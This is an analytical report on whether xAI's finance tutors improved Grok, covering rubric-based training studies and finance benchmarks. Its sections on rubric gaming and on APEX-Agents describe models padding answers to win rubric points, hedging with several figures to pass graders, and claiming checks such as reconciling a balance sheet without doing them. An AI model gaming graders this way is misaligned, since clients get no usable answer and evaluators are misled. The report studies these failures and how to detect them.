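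The results for AI-written rubrics are perhaps more relevant to xAI's hiring. When the AI could see a reference answer, its rubrics were about as good as the experts', and the one-point difference is too small to mean much on 1,000 questions. Without reference answers, the scores were roughly four points lower. This is another reason to spend scarce expert time on correct solutions and let AI draft more of the rubrics. Finance might need more human help, because the medical questions were short, averaging about 45 words in a related set, and did not involve large spreadsheets.

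The study also tested which criteria mattered. Using only the essential ones gave a score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Removing the criteria for common mistakes made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that AI is poor at anticipating such mistakes, because doing so often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. A lender who has seen dozens of bad financial models could probably do better. Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others slightly raised the score, to 38.8%, so carefully weighting criteria may be a poor use of a tutor's time. Generic rubrics that asked for things like concise and correct answers performed badly because they missed what each question required.

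Rubrics also made smaller, cheaper graders more useful. Across graders of different sizes, AI models trained with rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for those trained on overall marks. A smaller grader could save a lot of money for a company grading hundreds of thousands of answers.

It is unclear how well these findings apply to Grok. xAI describes Grok 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many as the AI model in the experiment. Training a large model with a simple rubric may add little that it hasn't already learned.

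Bansal and colleagues' experiment was closer to finance, though it was not about financial modelling. They wanted an AI model to rewrite a user's question so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained what was wrong with the weak ones. The team turned those explanations into a four-part rubric, then combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had worked.

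The researchers trained a very small AI model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 79,000 questions and set aside another 9,000 for evaluation. Under right-or-wrong scoring, only 6.5% of groups contained answers with different scores, compared with 44% under the combined score. The trained model was up to 6% better at getting the right material into the top three search results than versions trained on simpler rewards. That improvement is modest, but it is a good result for 100 expert judgements. Because the questions were general ones from a public collection, the result is stronger evidence for the method than for the value of financial expertise.

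*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work in which combining automatic checks with rubric scores worked better than using either alone. This combination suits lending particularly well because software can check the debt repayment to the nearest cent, while a rubric can be used to assess the reasons for waiving a breach.

### Satisfying the rubric but not the client

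Training on a rubric works best while the rubric is a good guide to what the client needs. It can stop being one when, for example, a model can raise its score by writing long answers that pick up easy points.

A fund might ask Grok whether to waive a borrower's breach of its debt limit. Grok could write a memo that calculates the excess debt, describes three options, lists seven risks and recommends close monitoring. The memo might meet every criterion in the tutor's rubric, but the fund would still not know whether to grant the waiver. An AI grader that reads only the memo might also give credit for a claim like "I have reconciled the balance sheet" without checking the spreadsheet to see whether the two sides match.

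Training that corrects one problem can create another. Grok 4.7 came out later than Musk had planned, and *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, gave a possible reason. The penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning may have been too heavy, so the model gave up on hard tasks too early and did not check its work properly. The account is secondhand, but when xAI released Grok 4.7 a week later, it advertised improvements in both areas, saying the model worked longer on difficult tasks and checked its work more carefully. When Grok works on a financial model, such a penalty could lead it to skip the checks that would catch a broken formula.

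Developers can look for gaming of the rubric by keeping some expert evaluations out of training. If rubric scores keep rising but lenders stop preferring the newer answers, the rubric has probably stopped being useful and needs revising. The finance tutors' work is therefore hard to finish in one go, because a rubric that was adequate for Grok in March may be easy for a later version to exploit, and xAI would need experienced people to notice.

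### Whether the gains carry over

xAI could not write a training task for everything a bank might ask, so the value of its finance data depends on whether practice on one problem improves Grok's work on others. The direct evidence is limited. Gunjal and colleagues trained an AI model on about 20,000 science questions with rubrics, then tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in science. The best version did up to 7% better than one trained on overall marks. This is a relative figure: a 7% gain would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%.

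Training with marking schemes for written answers also helped the AI model with multiple-choice questions. That is encouraging, because the model could not have gained those marks by adding headings or mentioning extra topics. But the researchers had chosen training questions to match the subjects in GPQA-Diamond, so they tested whether the gains carried over to a new format but not whether they carried over to new subjects.

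General-Reasoner trained an AI model on 200,000 questions from several fields, including physics, finance and policy. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects, rose by ten points. The training mixed the fields together, so there is no way to tell how much the finance questions contributed or whether they helped with anything outside finance.

Some skills probably carry over from one area of finance to another. An analyst who can trace cash through a leveraged loan will find it easier to value a takeover, because both jobs involve linked forecasts and careful treatment of debt. Conventions carry over less well. For example, knowing the order in which a pool of mortgages pays its investors is of little help in writing a fairness opinion. Too much practice in one field could even do harm. If Grok trained mostly on distressed debt, it might overestimate the risk that ordinary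 borrowers will default.

Gains could also come from training outside finance. xAI has argued that Grok 4.6's ability to do office work depends on its coding, since an agent that can write and run code can also handle files and software. The company gave Grok 4.6 extra training on anonymised records of work in Cursor. If Grok then built better spreadsheets, programmers' work might have contributed as much as bankers' work.

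## Testing whether Grok improved at finance

Grok became much better at building financial models during 2026. Grok 4.20, which was available when Bloomberg reported the hiring drive in March, scores about 12% on a test of spreadsheet work for bankers. Grok 4.7, the newest version with a score as of October, gets 67%. It is unclear how much xAI's finance tutors contributed to this, because xAI changed many other things about Grok in the same months.

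### Building financial models in Excel

Both scores come from the *Excel Modeling Benchmark* run by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models on professional work. Finance experts wrote and reviewed the tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least five hours. The AI model must produce a working Excel file from a written request and source files, such as a company's past accounts. The tasks cover the usual work of junior bankers, including takeovers, valuations and forecasts.

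Every AI model does each task in two ways. In template mode, it fills in a workbook with a fixed layout, and a cell counts only if it matches the experts' answer exactly. In scratch mode, it starts with an empty file and can earn partial credit for its numbers, formulas and presentation. There is no pass mark. These were the results on 20 October 2026:

| AI model | Available by | Overall | Template | Scratch | Cost per task |
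|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.20 | March | 11.7% | 8.8% | 14.1% | $0.47 |
| Grok 4.3 | April | 18.4% | 6.8% | 29.4% | $0.63 |
| Grok 4.5 | July | 52.9% | 38.3% | 67.3% | $1.55 |
| Grok 4.6 | August | 62.7% | 54.7% | 70.8% | $3.06 |
| Grok 4.7 | October | 67.0% | 65.6% | 67.8% | $6.48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 71.7% | 74.8% | 69.1% | $5.83 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 75.2% | 79.6% | 70.8% | $11.80 |
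| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 76.7% | 80.8% | 72.6% | $15.93 |

Grok's score nearly tripled between April and July, with large gains both in building financial models from scratch and in filling in templates. Since then, almost all of the improvement has been in templates. Grok 4.7 is hardly better than Grok 4.5 at building a model from scratch, but it is much better at filling in a template correctly. This is useful in banks, where analysts often have to work in a house template.

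Nineteen AI models still scored higher than Grok 4.7. It trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 15 points on templates but by only five in scratch mode. Grok is also expensive for its accuracy. GPT-6 Sol scored 71.5% at $1.28 a task, about a fifth of Grok's price.

Like nearly all the AI models, Grok 4.7 did worst on leveraged buyouts (takeovers paid for largely with debt) and discounted cash flow valuations, scoring 57% and 58%. Both involve a long chain of calculations, so an early mistake carries through to later results. In scratch mode, Grok passed 86% of the checks on formulas but only 60% of those on numbers. A formula can refer to the right cells and still give the wrong result if one of those cells contains an error.

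Vals has since issued a version 1.1 with a different AI grader, so newer scores are not strictly comparable with these.

### Answering questions about company filings

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests AI models with questions about listed companies' public filings, pitched at the level of a second- or third-year banking analyst. One question involves ranking large American banks by how much capital they hold above the legal minimum. Financial experts reviewed the 927 questions. Vals bases its scores on 450 that it keeps private so that developers can't train on them.

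The scoring is stricter than in the Excel test. Three AI models grade each answer against a list of weighted checks, and an answer that fails a "dealbreaker" check scores zero. In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.9%. Grok, whose newest version was then 4.3, was not among the leaders. When only answers that passed every check counted, no AI model reached 46%. On questions that involved financial modelling, the best score was 23%.

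Changes between versions of a benchmark can easily be mistaken for changes in AI's ability. Claude Opus 4.7 led Finance Agent with 64.4% in May, according to CallSphere's *Claude Opus 4.7 Tops Vals AI Finance Agent Benchmark at 64.37%* (2026). By June the top score was more than six points lower. The May score apparently came from the previous version, and Vals had since written harder questions and narrowed the margin for rounding errors.

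Even a carefully reviewed question can have a debatable answer. Vals published one about whether Centene, an American health insurer, owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The AI model answered that Centene as a whole did not but some of its state plans did, and it cited $87.5 million that a subsidiary had paid out in Missouri. It lost marks for not stating that the company owed no rebate in either year, though an insurance specialist might well have preferred its answer.

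### Finding the right figures in a deal's files

APEX-Agents tests AI agents on tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. It belongs to Mercor, a company that recruits professionals and sells training data to AI developers. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, professionals spent five to ten days inventing the files for each fictional project, then wrote tasks that an agent could solve only by using those files. The bankers among them came from firms including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan.

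Mercor ranks AI models mainly by their mean score, the average share of the criteria they meet. It also reports Pass@1, which counts a task only if the AI model meets every criterion on a single attempt. In one sample task, the AI model has to edit a merger model to show how the deal affects two groups of shareholders for each combination of two prices and two cash portions of the payment. The answer is eight percentages, each of which must be right to two decimal places. If an AI model had a 95% chance of getting each one right, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass 66% of the time (0.95⁸). In practice its mistakes would often occur together, which would raise the pass rate.

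When Rothman, Burstein and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark in January, the best AI model completed 24.0% of the tasks across all three fields. By September, Grok 4.6 completed 65.0% of the banking tasks, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*. It ranked fourth, behind Gemini 3.7 Flash (71.3%), Claude Opus 5.5 (69.3%) and Claude Opus 5 (66.6%).

Hedged answers had inflated some scores on this benchmark. In early July, Mercor found that AI models were giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. Its graders checked whether the right figure was present, so a model that listed three share prices could pass if one was correct, even though a client would not know from that answer what to bid.

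*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the repairs. Mercor's experts rechecked the tasks and kept 80 in each field, and a new AI grader gives no credit for hedging. The new grader wrongly rejects 8.0% of correct work, up from 5.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version with 68.6% across the three fields.

Grok 4.6 scored 65.0% on the older set of 160 banking tasks. Mercor had been removing the scores of AI models that hedged, so Grok probably did not get its result by hedging, but its score is not comparable with scores on version 1.1.

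Scores on the updated benchmark also depend heavily on whether an AI model looks for information. Mercor put some of the necessary assumptions in emails and other files, as they might be at a bank. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93% of its attempts. Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, although searching greatly improved its results. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it to search messages, without teaching it any more finance.

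The software around an AI model also affects its score. In the ranking that includes Grok, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 66.7% of the available banking marks. It scored 55.7% on Mercor's general results page, apparently on the same measure. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which led Finance Agent in June, completed only 11.9% of Mercor's banking tasks. A single score is therefore weak evidence of how Grok would perform in a bank.

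### GDPval and similar tests

Unlike the other benchmarks, OpenAI's GDPval asks professionals to compare an AI model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The model passes a comparison if it wins or ties. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Finance and insurance is one of nine sectors, so it has about 150 tasks if they are spread evenly. Some of these are for jobs such as customer service that involve no financial modelling.

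The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval that compares AI models with one another and turns the results into chess-style ratings. No version of Grok was in the top 15 in November, when *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Claude Opus 5 fifteenth with 1730. At that 136-point difference, Opus 5.5 would win about 69% of comparisons between the two. However, the ranking covers all occupations and has no separate score for finance.

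Grok did better in a similar test. Snorkel AI's *Grok 4.5 Testing Results* (2026) compared three AI models on about 2,000 workplace tasks written by experts. Grok 4.5 met every criterion on 29% of them, GPT-5.5 on 22% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21%. But Claude did best on tasks for financial managers. At xAI's request, Snorkel ran Grok in xAI's own program, Grok Build, and used a different program for the other two models. With so many tasks, Grok's seven-point lead over GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in software could explain some of it.

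### Other explanations for the higher scores

The timing is consistent with the tutors having helped. xAI was advertising its specialist finance jobs by the end of January, and Grok's largest gain on the Excel test came between April and July. Experts hired in February could have written a lot of training data by then.

But xAI made other changes that could have had the same effect. It trained Grok 4.5 alongside the coding company Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also promoted the model mainly for coding and work with software tools, skills that also help in the Vals test. xAI charged more for Grok 4.5 too, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, up from $1.25 and $2.50 for Grok 4.3. The higher prices suggest that the underlying model may have been larger, though price is only a rough guide to size.

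xAI's improvements to the fine-tuning of Grok 4.6 concentrated on science and programming, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Later versions also did more work on each task. Grok 4.7 used 5.4 million tokens per financial model, about three and a half times as many as Grok 4.5. Some of its higher score may come from spending longer on the same problem.

The gains were also very even across the seven types of Excel task that Vals tests. If the tutors had been especially useful in one subject, one might expect that subject to stand out.

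| Type of task | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.7 | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leveraged buyouts | 9% | 57% | 48 |
| Discounted cash flow | 11% | 58% | 47 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 27% | 76% | 49 |
| Company forecasts | 16% | 64% | 48 |
| Comparisons with similar companies | 17% | 65% | 48 |
| Summaries of company data | 29% | 84% | 55 |
| Other | 18% | 65% | 47 |

Six of the seven gains are within two points of each other. The exception is summarising data, which probably requires the least financial expertise. This pattern looks more like a general improvement in handling spreadsheets than the effect of lessons on particular kinds of deal. The tutors may still have contributed, since they covered many subjects and could have raised all the scores together.

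Grok was already good at understanding long credit agreements, an important part of a lender's job, before the jump. Grok 4.3 scored 68.5% on Vals AI's *CorpFin v2*, which tests this skill, and still ranked eighth in August, less than five points behind the leader. But it ranked 72nd of 77 on the Excel test. Training on code could plausibly fix this weakness in building spreadsheets.

Other companies' AI models improved quickly too. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, scores 26% on the Excel test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 72%. The Chinese model Kimi went from 28% to 67% between versions K2.5 and K3. Grok gained more than either, but it started lower. The other models' gains make it harder to credit Grok's improvement to anything unique to xAI, though the comparison is imperfect because their developers may also have used finance experts.

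Some evidence suggests that specialised training can help. Ling 3.0 Flash, a Chinese AI model, scored 25.0% on the Excel test, while Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, presumably adapted for finance, scored 36.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that involved building workbooks from scratch. The finance version still scored far below Grok 4.5 and many other general-purpose models. It is unclear what else changed between the two versions, or whether finance professionals were involved.

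### A test of the tutors' contribution

xAI could get a much better answer by making two copies of the same version of Grok. It would train one with the finance tutors' data and the other with an equal amount of general data, using the same computing power and training method. It would then give both copies the same tools, time limit and number of attempts. A difference in their results would probably come from the data.

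It would be worth the extra expense to train a third copy on finance tasks written by AI, with no help from professionals. If that copy did as well as the one trained on the tutors' work, finance data would be useful, but xAI might not need bankers to produce it.

Experts who did not write the training data should write new test tasks. Otherwise the first copy might do well because it had learned one group's spreadsheet layouts. xAI would also need tasks on private credit, structured finance and distressed debt, which were central to its recruitment but have no separate categories in the Excel test.

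The graders should not know which copy of Grok produced which file, because a grader who expects the trained copy to do better may be more forgiving of its mistakes. xAI would have to remove identifying information from the files and shuffle their order. It should also choose its main measure in advance, since a company that tries ten measures can usually find one that improved.

This would cost little by xAI's standards. Bankers needed 57 hours for each finished task in *BankerToolBench*. At that pace, 400 tasks would take 22,800 hours, or $2.28 million at xAI's top rate. Grading two files per task, at two and a half hours per file, would add $200,000. Running both copies would cost about $5,000 at Grok 4.7's price in the Excel test. The larger expense might be computing power for the extra training, but xAI could limit it by separating the copies late in the process.

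Snorkel did something similar on a smaller scale when it trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small AI model, on 1,105 expert-written professional tasks. After training, the model completed 40.7% of OpenAI's public GDPval tasks, up from 31.9%. This comparison is more informative than one between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 because it uses the same model before and after training. But Snorkel sells expert data, an AI judged the results, and the tasks were not specifically about finance. The comparison also can't show whether the same amount of training on cheaper tasks would have worked as well.

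### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the copy of Grok without the tutors' data passes 50% of its tasks and the copy with it passes 58%. Whether the eight-point gap means anything depends on the number of tasks, because either copy might happen to get an easier set. If each copy gets its own random set of n tasks, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is

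√(0.50 × 0.50/n + 0.58 × 0.42/n)

With 100 tasks each, the standard error is about 7.0 percentage points, so the gap is only 1.1 standard errors. If the two copies were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about a quarter of the time. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors. Increasing the number of tasks to 400 each halves the standard error to 3.5 points, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The same gap is then 2.3 standard errors, which would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

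Giving both copies the same tasks usually helps, because neither can be lucky with an easier set. Only the tasks on which they differ then affect the gap. Suppose that out of 100 tasks both copies pass 45, both fail 37, only the trained copy passes 13 and only the other passes five. The totals are still 58 and 50, but the standard error is

√(13 + 5 − (13 − 5)²/100) / 100

or about 4.2 points.

| Test | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
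|---|---:|---:|
| Separate sets of 100 tasks | 7.0 points | 1.1 |
| Separate sets of 400 tasks | 3.5 points | 2.3 |
| The same 100 tasks | 4.2 points | 1.9 |
| The same 400 tasks, with results in the same proportions | 2.1 points | 3.8 |

Sharing a set of tasks helps because two versions of one AI model are likely to find many of the same tasks difficult. It would help much less if they succeeded and failed on completely different tasks.

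By the same arithmetic, Grok 4.6's 6.3-point deficit to the leader on Mercor's 160 banking tasks is about 1.2 standard errors if one treats the results as separate samples, so the two models' order could easily be luck. Snorkel's 8.8-point gain on the 220 public GDPval tasks is about 1.9 standard errors, and the evidence is somewhat stronger than that because the tasks were the same both times.

Grok's jump on the Excel test is too large to be explained by chance. Grok 4.3 scored 18.4% ± 1.7 points (Vals AI, 2026), and Grok 4.5 scored 52.9% ± 3.1 points (Vals AI, *Grok 4.5*, 2026). If those margins are standard errors, as they are in Finance Agent, the difference between the two scores is almost ten standard errors. The later rise of four points from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 is much less certain. A larger sample would make it clearer that Grok improved, but it would not separate the effect of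 the tutors' work from the effect of Cursor's.

### Finance products from xAI and its rivals

xAI's most visible finance feature is for households. In September 2026, Grok Bot began letting people link their bank, card and investment accounts and ask for help with spending and investments. Musk promoted it on 26 September with the words "Grok @Bot can manage your finances", as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). The outlet saw it as a competitor to budgeting apps and said it was unclear how xAI would handle the account data.

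Coaching households on their finances is quite different from the work xAI recruited credit experts to teach. A person who asks why they overspent in August needs Grok to sort transactions and explain the result clearly, while a lender needs it to forecast a borrower's cash under several scenarios and identify when the borrower will breach a covenant. The tax returns xAI collected from its staff are closer to household coaching. Vals AI tests the two separately, and its *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* did not place Grok among the top three AI models for coaching households in November.

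OpenAI has targeted banks more directly. In September it launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, which uses GPT-6 Astra for research, financial models and client documents. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI targets Wall Street bankers with a new version of ChatGPT* that Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore had helped OpenAI decide which features bankers needed. Customers can connect their own files or their Bloomberg and FactSet data, and OpenAI supplies data from companies such as PitchBook. Banks need an enterprise subscription and must apply for access.

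Anthropic launched a product for financial firms earlier, in 2025. In May 2026 it added ten ready-made finance agents and a data partnership with Moody's, according to CallSphere.

These data arrangements may matter to a bank as much as a few points on a benchmark, because a model that builds excellent spreadsheets is of limited use if an analyst has to paste in every figure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic also face competition from specialised companies such as Rogo and Hebbia, which sell software to the same banks. To win banks' business, xAI would need good connections to financial data as well as a better Grok.

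Bloomberg reported that Apollo, Morgan Stanley and Valor had started using Grok by May, before xAI released the versions that did well on the Excel test. Those results therefore can't be why they started, and the firms' ties to Musk's businesses may explain it better. Morgan Stanley also helped develop OpenAI's product, which shows that a bank can use Grok without relying on it for everything.

Better evidence of adoption would show what people at these firms use Grok for and how much they have to check its work. OpenAI has published an example of this kind for its own products in its marketing. Analysts at an asset management firm used to take about an hour to assemble a one-page company summary, and now take about five minutes with finance software that Model ML builds on OpenAI's models. A comparable figure for Grok would be more persuasive if it included the time analysts spent correcting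 the result.
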